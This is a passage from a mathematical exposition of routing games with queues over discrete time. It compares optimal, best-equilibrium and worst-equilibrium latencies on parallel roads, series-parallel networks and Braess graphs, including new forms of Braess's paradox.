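Later travellers cannot get rid of the queue even if they try. Suppose that in the worst equilibrium on the roads with times 1 and 3, both members of one generation take the long road to help those behind them. They need 3 and 4 steps, and the wait on the short road falls from two steps to one. Both travellers in the next generation then choose the short road and need 2 and 3 steps, which brings the wait back to two steps. The first generation's total rises from 6 steps to 7 and the second's falls from 6 to 5, so the combined total is still 12.

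By the theorem, the flows coincide in the worst equilibrium, but in other equilibria they may coincide only on average. For example, three roads have capacity 1 and transit times 1, 1 and 3, and three travellers depart per step. In one equilibrium, one traveller per generation takes the long road. The other two both take the first road in one generation and both take the second in the next, alternating forever. Each generation needs 8 steps in total, so the alternation changes nobody's travel time, but no generation takes the planner's routes.

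### The best equilibrium

The theorem does not cover the best equilibrium, but counting exits gives a formula for that too. Let Γ′ be the combined capacity of the roads with a transit time strictly below τ*. Then

BEq = d · τ* − Γ′.

A traveller can have a latency below τ* only on one of these shorter roads. With each new generation, Γ′ more early exits on these roads come within reach, and the generation's d travellers take the earliest free exits. Since d is larger than Γ′, the early exits run out after finitely many generations. From then on, at most Γ′ travellers in each generation have a latency of τ* − 1, and the rest need τ* steps. The total latency of such a generation therefore lies between d · τ* − Γ′ and d · τ* in every equilibrium.

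Where the total falls in this range depends on the travellers who need τ* steps. Their latency is the same whether they leave by a shorter road or by the longest one. If they take the longest road, all Γ′ early exits are free for the next generation, and the total stays at the lower end. If they take the shorter roads, they use up exits that would have given the next generation a latency of τ* − 1. Once no such exits are left, the total is d · τ*.

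On parallel roads, the best equilibrium saves the average traveller less than one step compared with the worst. With transit times 1, 3 and 5 and three departures per step, the best equilibrium latency (BEq) is 15 − 2 = 13.

If the longest road has spare capacity, an equilibrium can also move back and forth between the two ends of the range. Suppose the road with transit time 3 has capacity 2, and two travellers still depart per step. When the wait on the short road is two steps, both travellers may take the long road, each with a latency of 3, and the wait falls to one step. It cannot fall further, because with a one-step wait the next traveller strictly prefers the short road. The total latency can then alternate between 5 and 6.

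### One traveller too many

WEq depends on τ*, the transit time of the longest road needed, so it jumps when the number of travellers departing per step exceeds the combined capacity of the shorter roads. The table shows the latencies for three roads with capacity 1 and transit times 1, 3 and 5 when one, two or three travellers depart per step.

| Departures per step | Opt | BEq | WEq | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
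|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 1.44 | 1.67 |

When a planner assigns the routes, each additional traveller adds only the transit time of the next road to total latency. In equilibrium, she also makes all shorter roads as slow as the new one.

The jump is much larger if the short road is wide. Suppose the short road takes 1 step and has capacity 100, while the long road takes 10 steps. With 100 departures per step, everyone takes the short road without waiting, and both Opt and WEq are 100. With 101, Opt rises to 110, but WEq rises to 1,010 because every trip in the worst equilibrium takes 10 steps. Even in the best equilibrium, the total is 910.

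Widening the short road has equally uneven effects. There are still 101 departures per step, and the long road has room for everybody. If the short road has capacity 50, Opt is 50 + 510 = 560 and WEq is 1,010. Doubling the capacity to 100 lowers Opt to 110 but leaves WEq at 1,010, so the price of anarchy rises from 1.8 to 9.2. At capacity 101, nobody needs the long road, and WEq falls to 101.

Making the short road faster does not help in the worst equilibrium either. If its transit time falls from 5 steps to 1, the queue grows until the wait is 9 steps instead of 5, and everyone then needs 10 steps, as before. Only travellers who depart while the queue is still growing benefit.

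Thresholds of this kind also exist in the continuous model. Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time with Capacity Increases* that small changes in capacity affect the steady-state travel time only if they cross a threshold.

### How large the ratio can get

The formulas for Opt and WEq give a simple bound on the price of anarchy. In the worst equilibrium nobody needs more than the longest transit time, and under the planner nobody needs less than the shortest. Hence

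price of anarchy ≤ (longest transit time) / (shortest transit time),

as Scarsini and colleagues note. The capacities do not appear in this bound, but they determine how close a network comes to it.

To show that one cannot improve the bound, Scarsini and colleagues use two roads again. The short one has transit time 1 and capacity Nᵖ, and the long one has transit time N and capacity 1, where N and p are whole numbers. With Nᵖ + 1 departures per step, both roads are needed. The planner sends a single traveller along the long road, so

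WEq / Opt = (Nᵖ + 1) · N / (Nᵖ + N) = (Nᵖ + 1) / (Nᵖ⁻¹ + 1).

As p grows, this ratio approaches N, the ratio of the two transit times. With N = 10, it is 5.5 for p = 1, about 9.2 for p = 2 and about 9.9 for p = 3. Since N can be any whole number, the price of anarchy of parallel roads has no upper limit.

The example resembles Pigou's two roads, where traffic on the narrow road also makes it as slow as the wide one. In static routing games with affine delays, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3. Here the ratio is unbounded even though transit times are constant, because the wait on a road can grow to any length while the flow through it stays at its capacity.

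The best equilibrium is nearly as bad as the worst. With N = 10, the formula for BEq gives a price of stability of about 8.3 for p = 2 and 8.9 for p = 3, and the limit for large p is N − 1. Breaking every tie in the travellers' common interest would save less than one step per traveller.

The price of anarchy can be high only if almost all travellers fit on the shorter roads. The planner has to send at least d − Γ′ travellers along a road with transit time τ*, so Opt is at least (d − Γ′) · τ*, and the price of anarchy is at most d / (d − Γ′). If half of the travellers need the longest road, the price of anarchy is at most 2, no matter how long that road is. On two roads of capacity 1 with transit times 1 and 1 + g, the price of anarchy is (2g + 2)/(g + 2), which is below 2 for every g.

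High ratios also take a long time to develop. With N = 10 and p = 2, the inflow exceeds the capacity of the short road by only one traveller per step, and the formula for T₁ gives 100 · 9 / 1 = 900 generations before anyone takes the long road. For p = 3 it gives 9,000. Over the first 900 generations for p = 2, the average latency per traveller is about 5.5 steps, so the total latency is about 5 times the planner's. The ratio of 9.2 applies only when traffic continues at the same rate for much longer. If the inflow dropped below 100, the queue would shrink, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the inflow never drops.

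### The same roads without queues

A static game can use the same roads, with fixed transit times and a hard limit on the traffic each road can carry. In an equilibrium as Correa and colleagues define it, every road shorter than one in use is full. The travellers therefore fill the roads from the shortest upwards, as the planner does, so every equilibrium has total latency Opt. If two roads with transit times 1 and 3 can each carry one traveller, two travellers must take one road each, and their total latency is 4.

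*Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022) compares several proposed definitions of equilibrium for static games with hard limits. The choice of definition can matter when routes share a full edge. On parallel roads no two routes share an edge, so Correa and colleagues' definition and their stricter version of it select the same routings.

The static game thus gives a price of anarchy of 1 on roads where the game over time has a price of anarchy of 3/2, or of 9.2. Its steady-state flows are correct, but its latencies are too low because it leaves out the waiting that keeps the travellers on these roads. In the static game, a traveller on the long road would rather be on the short one, but a rule excludes her. In the game over time, she can join the short road whenever she likes, and she stays away only because the queue there is so long that switching would not shorten her trip.

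Static theory does have a quantity equal to this wait. Correa and colleagues cite Hearn's 1980 observation that the static equilibrium minimising the function Φ under the capacity limits is also an equilibrium of the game without limits if one adds a suitable extra delay to each full road. This delay is the road's shadow price, which for fixed transit times is the total travel time that one more unit of capacity there would save. One more place on the short road would move a traveller from a 3-step trip to a 1-step trip, saving 2 steps, which is also the permanent wait on the short road in the worst equilibrium. In general, the shadow price of a shorter road and the wait there are both τ* − τₑ.

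The static game treats this amount as a price and leaves it out of the total travel time. In the game over time, travellers spend it waiting in the queue. A toll on the short road that travellers dislike as much as 2 extra steps would have the same effect on their choices as the queue, without the waiting. Both roads would then seem 3 steps long to the first traveller of generation 1. Whichever she took, the second would prefer the other, and the next generation would find both roads free of queues. In every equilibrium, each road would have one traveller, and the total latency would be 4.

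The same explanation applies to Correa and colleagues' example of two roads with times 1 and 2, where the total rises from 3 to 4 when a steep delay replaces the hard limit. The steep delay adds the shadow price to the travel time on the short road, and the total of 4 equals WEq on these roads. A static model can therefore reproduce the total time of the worst equilibrium on parallel roads if it represents a full road by a delay instead of a barrier. It cannot account for the best equilibrium, where the total is 3 even though the short road is just as full.

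## Networks joined in series and in parallel

On parallel roads, a traveller chooses once, and any waiting she does is on the road she chose. In a chain of parallel networks, which are joined end to end, she chooses again at each junction, and the time she gets there depends on the queue she has just left. Scarsini and colleagues found exact formulas for a chain's optimal latency and worst equilibrium latency. They did not compute the best equilibria of the first three networks below, so those figures come from working through the rules of the game by hand.

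### Latencies add up along a chain

Each parallel network in the chain is a link, and the capacity of the chain is that of its narrowest link. Let d travellers depart at every step, where d is exactly this capacity. Scarsini and colleagues proved that

Opt = Opt₁ + Opt₂ + … + Opt_H,

WEq = WEq₁ + WEq₂ + … + WEq_H,

where Optₕ and WEqₕ are the latencies of link h on its own with d travellers per step. Write τ*ₕ for the transit time of the longest road needed in link h. Since WEqₕ = d · τ*ₕ, the worst equilibrium latency of the chain is d times the sum of these transit times.

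Every link can carry d travellers per step, so the planner can choose the fastest roads in each link separately, and no queue ever forms. The formula for the optimum follows from this.

For the worst equilibrium, suppose the travellers play the worst equilibrium of the first link. At most d travellers leave that link per step while its queues are growing, and from some time on exactly d do. The second link then receives a steady inflow of d, as if it stood alone, so its travellers can play its worst equilibrium too. Repeating this along the chain gives an equilibrium whose latency is the sum of the links' worst equilibrium latencies.

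Counting exits, as on parallel roads, shows that no UFR equilibrium is worse. Everyone in generation t reaches the end of the first link by step t + τ*₁. Suppose all earlier generations have left the second link before step t + τ*₁ + τ*₂. At that step, the roads of the second link that are no longer than τ*₂ have at least d exits, enough for all of generation t, whose members arrive in time to use them. Later generations cannot take these exits first, because in a UFR equilibrium nobody with lower priority gets ahead. So generation t also leaves the second link by that step. The same reasoning works for each further link, so nobody's latency exceeds the sum of the τ*ₕ.

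Because both totals are sums over the links, the price of anarchy of a chain is the average of its links' prices of anarchy, weighted by their optimal latencies. It therefore never exceeds the largest price of anarchy among the links. For example, a link with roads of 1 and 3 steps has a price of anarchy of 6/4, and a link with roads of 1 and 2 steps has a price of anarchy of 4/3. Joined end to end, the two links have a price of anarchy of (6 + 4)/(4 + 3), or about 1.43.

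### A queue that moves back and forth

Scarsini and colleagues give an example in which a link does not behave as it would on its own, although the formula for the worst case might suggest that each link does. The first link has roads of 1, 2 and 2 steps, and the second has two roads of 1 step each. All roads have capacity 1, so the second link is the narrowest and two travellers depart per step. The formulas give Opt = 3 + 2 = 5 and WEq = 4 + 2 = 6.

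In generation 1, the first traveller takes the short road and completes the trip in 2 steps. The second can reach the junction after 2 steps at best, either by queueing on the short road or by taking a longer one. If she queues, then in generation 2 the first traveller can queue behind her while the second takes a 2-step road. Both reach the junction after 2 steps and complete the trip in 3. Generation 3 finds the same queue, so every later generation can do the same, for a combined total of 6 steps per generation.

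The total is also 6 in an equilibrium where the queue never settles. In odd generations both travellers take the short road, and in even generations both take the 2-step roads. The queue on the short road then disappears every other step. The first traveller of the next odd generation finds the short road free and reaches the junction after 1 step, at the same time as the two who departed a step before her. The three enter a link that lets out two per step, and she has the lowest priority, so she waits there instead.

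| Equilibrium in the long run | Steps in the first link | Steps in the second link | Total per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same routes every time | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Alternating, odd generations | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Alternating, even generations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Best equilibrium | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Exactly two travellers depart at every step, but the number who reach the junction alternates between three and one. By exploiting ties, travellers could even produce a pattern that never repeats.

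The published proof of the upper bound depends on the exchange shown in the table. A link can let out more than d people in one step only if members of two generations leave it together, in which case the later generation has spent one step less on the link than the earlier one. This shorter time offsets the extra queue in the next link.

In the best equilibrium, the second traveller of every generation takes a 2-step road. This does not delay her, no queue forms, and each generation needs 2 + 3 = 5 steps. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 6/5.

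### A Nash equilibrium outside the definition

The exit count relies on everyone reaching the junction as early as possible. Another example from Scarsini and colleagues shows what can happen in a Nash equilibrium where they do not. Both links now have a road of 1 step and a road of 2 steps, each with capacity 1, and two travellers depart per step. The formulas give Opt = 3 + 3 = 6 and WEq = 4 + 4 = 8. A UFR equilibrium without queues also exists, so BEq = 6.

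Everyone in the first two generations takes the short road in both links. The last of these four travellers departs at step 2. She could reach the junction at step 4 by the long road, but she queues on the short one and gets there at step 5. She would leave the second link at step 6 either way, because if she arrived at step 4, her companion from the same generation would arrive then too and be ahead of her on the short road, and the long road takes 2 steps. Nobody overtakes her, since the next generation departs one step later and reaches the junction at step 5 at the earliest, where she wins the tie.

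Her choice does delay the people behind her, because she is still in the queue on the first short road when they get there. From generation 4 on, the first traveller of each generation takes both long roads and needs 4 steps. The second takes both short roads, waits two steps on the first and one on the second, and needs 5 steps, one more than the longest route would take without queues. The total is 9 steps per generation.

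On each link alone, every Nash equilibrium is a UFR equilibrium, so none has latency above 4. The extra step arises only because the links are joined. The formula for WEq would be false if WEq covered all Nash equilibria. The price of anarchy of this network is 4/3 over UFR equilibria and at least 3/2 over all Nash equilibria.

How much this matters depends on how travellers choose between routes that reach the destination at the same time. Under the UFR condition, they in effect choose the route that gets them to every junction earliest. A traveller who is unsure who might be behind her has a good reason to do so.

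### A queue that shortens later trips

Series-parallel networks can also join whole networks in parallel. The smallest one that is not a chain has one junction between source and destination. An access road leads from the source to the junction, and a fast exit and a slow exit lead from there to the destination. A direct road from source to destination bypasses the junction. In an example by Scarsini and colleagues, three travellers depart at each step.

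| Road | Transit time | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Access road | 0 | 2 |
| Fast exit | 0 | 1 |
| Slow exit | 1 | 1 |
| Direct road | 1 | 1 |

The planner sends one traveller along each of the three routes, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 steps per generation. This assignment is also an equilibrium. The first traveller takes the fast exit, which takes 0 steps. The second cannot do better than 1 step and takes the slow exit. The third takes the direct road, also in 1 step. No queue forms, and BEq = Opt = 2.

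The third traveller has an alternative, however. She can wait one step on the access road, which lets only two people through at a time, and then use the fast exit, which is free again by then. That too takes 1 step. But generation 2 now finds her on the access road, and its travellers can choose as follows:

| Traveller in generation 2 and later | Route | Waiting | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Access road, fast exit | 1 step at the fast exit | 1 |
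| Second | Direct road | None | 1 |
| Third | Access road, slow exit | 1 step on the access road | 2 |

The third traveller needs 2 steps although no route has a transit time above 1. Three people can reach the destination per step, and by the time she chooses, the two people ahead of her and the third traveller of the previous generation have taken all three places for the next step. Each later generation repeats the pattern, for a total of 4 steps per generation. Checking every way to break ties shows that all equilibria settle at a total of 2, 3 or 4, so WEq = 4. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

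Now suppose that one person is already waiting at the end of the fast exit when the first generation departs. The fast exit then takes 1 step, like the other two routes. One traveller from the first generation takes each route, since a second traveller on any of them would need 2 steps. The next generation faces the same queue on the fast exit and does the same. Every equilibrium has a total of 3. Lengthening the fast exit from 0 steps to 1 has the same effect without any queue.

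| | Opt | BEq | WEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One person already waiting at the fast exit | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast exit takes 1 step instead of 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Scarsini and colleagues present this as a new form of Braess's paradox, in which an initial queue or a slower road lowers the worst equilibrium latency. The best equilibrium latency rises. Travellers who would have settled on the efficient pattern lose one time step per generation, and even the planner cannot clear the initial queue, because the network has no spare capacity. The queue is therefore an improvement only when judged by the worst equilibrium, but it removes all uncertainty about latency, since every equilibrium now has the same latency.

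Where a queue forms matters as much as its length. One person waiting at the fast exit makes the three routes equally long, and nobody has a reason to crowd onto the access road. One person waiting on the access road also adds one step to the next generation's total if its travellers break ties well, but they can instead form a second queue, which permanently raises the total to 4.

The usual form of the paradox cannot occur in this network because every road belongs to a minimum cut. Closing any road leaves room for at most two travellers per step, so the queues grow forever. Scarsini and colleagues left open which networks can benefit from an initial queue and by how much.

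### Closing a road in a series-parallel network

In static routing games, Braess's paradox cannot occur on a series-parallel network. It requires a network that contains Braess's original one, in which a road connects two otherwise separate routes. Macko, Larson and Steskal (2010) found in *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* that the paradox can occur on series-parallel networks when traffic forms queues. They model traffic as a continuous flow and measure a network by the longest trip anyone makes.

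Their simplest network has the same four roads as the last example but different capacities. The access road and the fast exit take no time, and the slow exit and the direct road take time T. Suppose traffic enters at a rate of 1.1, and the capacities are 1.01 for the access road, 1.001 for the fast exit, 1.01 for the slow exit and 0.09 for the direct road. The following figures come from putting these numbers into Macko and colleagues' formulas.

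At first everyone takes the access road and the fast exit. Both are slightly too narrow, but most of the queue forms on the access road, where traffic enters at rate 1.1 and leaves at rate 1.01. After about 10T the two waits total T, with 0.9T of it on the access road. The direct road is then equally quick, so some traffic takes it. But the direct road is narrow and soon has a queue too, so the queue on the access road hardly shrinks.

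Meanwhile, traffic leaves the access road at rate 1.01 and the fast exit has capacity 1.001, so the queue at the fast exit keeps growing. The slow exit becomes attractive only when the wait at the fast exit alone has reached T, which happens for traffic that departs after about 110T. By then a trip takes about 1.83T, with 0.83T spent on the access road and T between the junction and the destination.

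Closing the fast exit, the fastest road in the network, leaves two routes that each take T. Their capacities add up to exactly 1.1, so no queue forms and every trip takes T. The longest trip is then about 45% shorter than with the exit open.

With capacities closer together, the ratio approaches 2. Macko and colleagues extend the network by repeating the pattern. At each of several junctions, a fast road leads to the next junction and a slow road leads straight to the destination. With n vertices, the ratio can get arbitrarily close to n − 1, because a wait of almost T builds up on each fast road in turn. In static games, the ratio is at most n/2, rounded down, on any network with n vertices.

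Such ratios require finely tuned capacities and take a long time to arise. The access road in the example is less than 1% wider than the fast exit, and the queue takes over a hundred times T to develop. Macko and colleagues show that whole-number capacities also work. But if every edge must have capacity 1, so that a wide road becomes many parallel edges, the number of edges in their construction grows exponentially with n.

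### Spare capacity and the long run

The inflow in these networks also matches their capacity exactly. An example in *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* has the same four roads, but its capacity is about 8% higher than the inflow. As before, two of the roads take no time and the other two take T. Travel time rises from 0 for the first traffic to 1.1T for traffic that departs at time 0.7T. After that, the queues on the access road and the direct road shrink, and from time 2T on, every trip takes exactly T.

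Closing the fast exit there would make every trip take T from the start. The longest trip would fall from 1.1T to T, so the network has a paradox by the measure of Macko and colleagues, but it has none in the long run. Keeping the exit open benefits travellers who depart early and harms only those who depart while trips take more than T.

Dahlmeier and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for continuous traffic on series-parallel networks. Except at certain critical capacities, a trip in the steady state takes as long as the longest route in use would take without queues, and increasing a road's capacity never increases the steady-state travel time. Neither statement holds for networks in general. An inflow equal to the network's capacity is a critical case, in which the long-run travel time in Macko and colleagues' networks can approach (n − 1)T.

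Scarsini and colleagues define their two ratios for this critical case, where d equals the capacity. If two people depart per step in their example instead of three, the access road has room for everybody, and three people can still reach the destination per step. Nobody then needs more than 1 step, the transit time of the longest route. The fourth step in WEq = 4 arises because the network has no spare capacity.

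### Which shapes are immune

Reversing a network, so that traffic flows from the old destination to the old source, makes no difference to Braess's paradox in static games, but it does in games with queues. In the reverse of Macko and colleagues' networks, traffic meets the narrowest fast road first. A queue forms only on that road, and it stops growing when the wait reaches T, because all routes are then equally quick. No trip takes longer than T, and closing a road cannot lower that maximum. If the roads into a town formed one of the original networks, closing one might shorten the morning commute but could not shorten the journey home.

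Macko and colleagues identified three small networks that produce the paradox, and proved that any larger network containing one of them can have it. The first is the network with an access road, two exits and a direct road. In the second, the two exits rejoin before the destination. The third is Braess's network. Macko and colleagues conjectured that no other shapes cause the paradox, but proved only a weaker result, that a network is free of it in both directions if and only if all its routes between any two points form a chain of parallel paths.

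Chen, Deng and Wang (2026) proved the conjecture for continuous traffic in September 2026, in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*. The immune networks are exactly those that consist of one bipolar pseudo-arborescence or of several joined end to end. In a bipolar pseudo-arborescence, exactly one road leaves each vertex other than the source and the destination. Roads may merge but never split after the source, so a traveller chooses her route only there.

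A chain of parallel networks belongs to this class because its junctions are the ends of its links, where all travellers meet again. The network with an access road and two exits does not, because some travellers choose a second time at its junction while others bypass it on the direct road. The reverse network, where two roads merge before the destination, is also immune.

The proof uses a procedure that fills the network with traffic, shortest routes first, as the planner does on parallel roads, and records the length of the longest route needed. Chen and colleagues show that closing a road cannot reduce this length on any series-parallel network. On a network whose roads only merge, the routes that come into use as the queues grow match the steps of this procedure.

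The match no longer holds when roads split again. In the example with capacities 1.01 and 1.001, the longest route needed has length T, yet trips take 1.83T. The queue on the access road makes the direct road attractive but does not relieve the fast exit behind the access road, where a second queue adds to the delay from the first.

For the same class, Chen and colleagues also confirmed a conjecture that a faster inflow never makes a fixed amount of traffic finish later. Their theorem on closing roads does not cover atomic travellers or the initial queues studied by Scarsini and colleagues.

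### When queues stay bounded

All these comparisons assume that WEq is finite. It is finite on a chain, since nobody's latency exceeds the sum of the τ*ₕ. For other networks, it helps to look at the number of travellers in the network at each step. A traveller with a latency of 5 steps adds 5 to the sum of these numbers over time. So if the number of travellers in the network stays bounded, its long-run average equals the long-run average total latency per generation.

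It does on series-parallel networks, as Cao and colleagues proved. Their limit for a UFR equilibrium on a network with m edges is (12m)ᵐ people. All edges in the theorem have transit time 1 and capacity 1, but three edges in a row can represent a road that takes 3 steps, and several edges side by side can represent a wide road. Scarsini and colleagues showed that splitting a wide road this way leaves the equilibrium costs unchanged.

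The bound shows that WEq is finite, but it can be far larger than the actual value. For example, two roads with transit times 1 and 3 count as four edges, which gives a bound of about 5.3 million people, while the worst equilibrium has six.

A proof for series-parallel networks would normally build the network up from single edges and show at each step that queues remain bounded. This approach fails when two networks are joined in parallel, because selfish travellers may send more traffic into one branch than it can carry, as the first generations do on parallel roads, even when the total inflow is within the combined capacity.

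Cao and colleagues overcame the difficulty by showing that the two branches cannot become too unequal. If one holds n₁ people and the other n₂, then

n₁ ≤ D · (L + n₂ + 1),

where L is the length of the longest route through the network and D is the largest number of edges that enter any one vertex. To see why, consider the last person to enter a very crowded branch. Only a few people can leave it per step, so those ahead of her need a long time to get out. Had she chosen the other branch, she would have passed through it in a time limited by L and n₂, by the bound on latencies that Cao and colleagues had already proved. She would then have overtaken someone from an earlier generation, which cannot happen if that person was on an equilibrium route.

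The rest of the proof concerns the first minimum cut of each branch, the one nearest the source. If enough people are waiting in front of this cut, all its edges are busy. When two branches are joined in parallel, their cuts together form the minimum cut of the combined network. Because of the inequality, a large crowd in front of the combined cut must be spread over both branches. Both cuts are then busy and together let out at least as many people per step as enter the network, so the crowd cannot grow any further.

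Both parts of the argument depend on the network being series-parallel. In a general network, one route from the source to a junction can be congested while another is empty, because many people on the congested route turn off before the junction and have no use for the empty one. A general network also need not have a single minimum cut that comes first. Cao and colleagues therefore left general networks open, along with Nash equilibria that lack the UFR property.

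For continuous traffic, *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* proves that queues stay bounded on every network whenever the inflow is within the network's capacity. The proof is hard because people who departed at different times can arrive at the minimum cut together, so the flow into it may temporarily exceed its capacity by an arbitrarily large factor, and because some queues can vanish and form again many times. With countable travellers, Cao and colleagues' theorem covers only series-parallel networks. To establish that WEq is finite on any other network, one has to trace that network's equilibria.

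## Braess networks, where the worst equilibrium is n − 1 times the best

The smallest network that is not series-parallel is the four-vertex network of Braess's paradox, also called the Wheatstone network. No general theorem bounds its queues when travellers are countable, but it is small enough to trace by hand. Scarsini and colleagues found that its worst equilibrium has three times the latency of its best one. They then built larger networks of the same kind with n vertices, where this ratio is n − 1.

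### Five generations on four vertices

Five roads connect the source s, the junctions v and w, and the destination t. Each road has capacity 1, and two travellers depart at every step.

| Road | Transit time |
|---|---|
| s→v | 0 |
| v→w (the middle road) | 0 |
| w→t | 0 |
| s→w | 1 |
| v→t | 1 |

The middle route s→v→w→t takes no time when it is empty. The two outer routes, s→v→t and s→w→t, take 1 step each. The planner sends one traveller along each outer route, so Opt = 2.

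The bad equilibrium runs as follows.

| Generation | First traveller | Second traveller | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle route, 0 steps | Middle route, 1 step | 1 |
| 2 | Middle route, 1 step | s→w→t, 2 steps | 3 |
| 3 | Middle route, 2 steps | s→v→t, 3 steps | 5 |
| 4 | s→w→t, 2 steps | Middle route, 3 steps | 5 |
| 5 and later | s→v→t, 3 steps | s→w→t, 3 steps | 6 |

In generation 1, the second traveller follows the first and waits one step on s→v, although s→w→t would also have taken her 1 step. Because she queued, the first traveller of generation 2 faces a one-step wait on s→v. The middle route and s→w→t now both take 1 step, and this traveller takes the middle route. The second traveller of generation 2 takes s→w→t, reaches w at the same time as the first, loses the tie and waits a step at the end of w→t.

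The travellers in generation 3 therefore face a wait on s→v and another on w→t. The first needs 2 steps on any of the three routes and chooses the middle one. The second queues behind her on s→v and then takes the slow road v→t, for a total of 3 steps. In generation 4, the first traveller is better off on s→w→t. The second needs 3 steps on any route and takes the middle one.

From then on, the waits on s→v and w→t are two steps each. Each outer route takes 3 steps and the middle route takes 4, so nobody uses the middle road again. Every later generation needs 6 steps in total, and WEq = 6.

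In the best equilibrium, the first traveller of generation 1 still takes the middle route, because no other route gets her there in 0 steps. Her companion takes s→w→t and needs 1 step. In every later generation one traveller takes each outer route, nobody waits, and the total is 2. So BEq = Opt = 2, the price of stability is 1, and the price of anarchy is 3.

### Four ties that cost everyone else

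A few travellers cause the difference between 2 and 6. The roads s→v and w→t together let out two people per step. A traveller on an outer route uses one of these roads, but a traveller on the middle route uses both. Two travellers per step on the outer routes therefore take up all the places, and each trip on the middle route leaves one extra person in the queues. Because inflow equals capacity, no later step has a free place to make up for it.

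The very first traveller is an exception. She leaves w→t at step 1, before anyone who takes s→w could have got there, so she fills a place that would have gone to waste. If M is the number of travellers who ever take the middle route, the long-run total is therefore

2 + (M − 1) = M + 1.

M is 5 in the bad equilibrium and 1 in the best one. Checking every way to break ties shows that M always lies between these two values, and that only the first traveller strictly prefers the middle route. In the bad equilibrium, four others also take the middle route, although each has an outer route that is just as quick, and each of their choices adds one step to the total of every later generation.

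On the four-vertex network with these transit times, the entire loss comes from how ties are broken. On parallel roads, early travellers queue because the long road would take them longer, and tie-breaking changes the average trip time by less than one step.

### Closing a road that nobody uses

Without the middle road, the network has two separate routes of 1 step each. The two travellers in each generation take different routes, so no queue forms and every equilibrium has a total latency of 2. Removing the road cuts the worst equilibrium latency to a third.

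In the static version of Braess's paradox, all traffic takes the new road, and closing it relieves the two roads at its ends. Here the road is empty in the steady state, which is why Scarsini and colleagues find the result more paradoxical than the static one. The road raises latency in the first four generations, and the queues keep it high afterwards.

Closing the middle road therefore helps only if it happens before the queues form. If the authorities close it in generation 5, both outer routes still take 3 steps, each still receives one traveller per step, and the total stays at 6. Once the queues exist, only a gap in the inflow can shorten them. If nobody departs for one step, both queues lose a person and the total drops from 6 to 4, although new ties can push it up again.

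The Braess ratio is the largest factor by which removing one or more edges can lower the equilibrium latency. In static games with infinitely small travellers this is unambiguous, because all equilibria of a game have the same total latency. When equilibria differ in latency, the ratio depends on which ones are compared. Scarsini and colleagues compare the worst equilibrium before the removal with the worst one after it, which gives 6/2 = 3. Comparing the best equilibria instead would show no improvement, since both have a total latency of 2.

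The Braess ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy. Any equilibrium that arises after closing roads uses routes that a planner could also impose on the full network, so its latency is at least Opt. The two ratios are equal if closing roads restores the optimum, as it does here. They can also differ widely, as in the network with an access road and two exits, where the price of anarchy is 2 but closing any road only makes the equilibrium worse.

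No static game of this type allows a factor of 3 from a single road. *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* (Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2011) proves that, with one source, one destination and any continuous delays that never fall with traffic, removing c edges lowers the common travel time by at most a factor of c + 1. For one edge the limit is 2, and Braess's own network approaches it if the delays on its two variable edges are steep enough.

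### The larger Braess graphs

To get larger ratios, Scarsini and colleagues use a family of networks that Roughgarden defined for static games. The k-th Braess graph has the vertices s, t, v₁, …, vₖ and w₁, …, wₖ, so n = 2k + 2. Each of its 4k + 1 edges has capacity 1, and their transit times are as follows.

| Edges | Transit time |
|---|---|
| s→vᵢ, vᵢ→wᵢ and wᵢ→t, for i = 1, …, k | 0 |
| vᵢ→wᵢ₋₁, for i = 2, …, k | 1 |
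| v₁→t and s→wₖ | 1 |

For k = 1 this is the four-vertex network. In general there are k shortcuts s→vᵢ→wᵢ→t, which take no time, and k + 1 slow routes, which take 1 step each:

- Q₁ is s→v₁→t.
- Qᵢ is s→vᵢ→wᵢ₋₁→t, for i = 2, …, k.
- Qₖ₊₁ is s→wₖ→t.

The source has k + 1 outgoing roads, and k + 1 travellers depart at every step. The planner must fill all the roads to avoid queues. The traveller who arrives at wₖ from the source then fills wₖ→t, so the traveller at vₖ cannot use her shortcut and must continue to wₖ₋₁. There she fills wₖ₋₁→t, which blocks the shortcut from vₖ₋₁, and so on down to v₁. The only assignment without queues sends one traveller along each slow route, and Opt = k + 1.

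An equilibrium can reach this value. In generation 1, the first k travellers take the k shortcuts and the last takes Qₖ₊₁. In each later generation, one more traveller takes a slow route instead of a shortcut, until all k + 1 take slow routes. No queue ever forms. The total latency is 1 in the first generation, 2 in the second, and k + 1 from generation k + 1 onwards, so BEq = k + 1 too.

For the bad equilibrium, Scarsini and colleagues let indifferent travellers prefer the shortcuts. Queues then build up on the roads that leave the source and on those that enter the destination. When they stop growing, the wait is 2(k + 1 − i) steps on s→vᵢ and 2i steps on wᵢ→t. A traveller on Qᵢ, for i between 2 and k, needs

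2(k + 1 − i) + 1 + 2(i − 1) = 2k + 1 steps.

Q₁ and Qₖ₊₁ also take 2k + 1 steps, because each has a single wait of 2k steps. The shortcuts take 2k + 2, so nobody uses them any more. One traveller takes each slow route, exactly as the planner would have it, but

WEq = (k + 1)(2k + 1).

Dividing by k + 1 gives a price of anarchy of 2k + 1 = n − 1, while the price of stability is 1. Closing all k shortcuts before anyone departs leaves k + 1 separate routes of 1 step, so the Braess ratio is also n − 1. In a static game, removing k edges can reduce the equilibrium latency by a factor of at most k + 1, or n/2. Lin and colleagues recall that static networks attain this limit for every n.

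| k | Vertices | Opt | BEq | WEq | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 7 |
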